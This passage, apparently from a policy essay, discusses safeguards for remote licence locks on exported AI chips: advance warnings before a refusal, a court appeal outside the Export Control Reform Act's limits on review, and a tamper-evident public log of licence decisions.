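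A warning before the key holder refuses a renewal would protect companies from errors in its records, like those that led USASF to disable the cars of borrowers who had kept up their payments. A company whose chips seem to be missing could show an inspector where they are before the licence runs out. The warning would also alert a real smuggler, but this matters less than alerting one before a police raid, because hiding a chip doesn't renew its licence. The key holder would still have to keep false warnings rare, as the USASF case shows.

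Someone who loses the licence despite a warning needs a way to appeal, in case the refusal was unfair or political. The present bill would be a poor basis for appeals because Huizenga's amendment applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual court review of federal agencies. If the Commerce Department ever ran a lock under this law, a data centre in Malaysia would have little chance of challenging a refusal in an American court. Congress would need to create a separate appeal, preferably one that kept the chips running until it was decided. Smugglers would also appeal to gain time, but a 60-day appeal would give them only about 3% of a chip's five-year life.

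Finally, the key holder could record every licence it issued or refused in a log that outsiders can check and nobody can secretly alter. Web browsers already rely on public logs like this to catch forged website certificates. A log would help expose a bribed official who renewed a smuggler's licences, or a former employee who used an old password to disable customers' chips, as one did with the cars in Texas. It would have to hide customers' names, since companies don't want rivals to know how many chips they have. It would reveal abuse only afterwards, and wouldn't stop a government from openly cutting off a whole country. A buyer would be safe from such a cutoff only if other parties could renew the licences without that government's consent, or if the chips had no lock.
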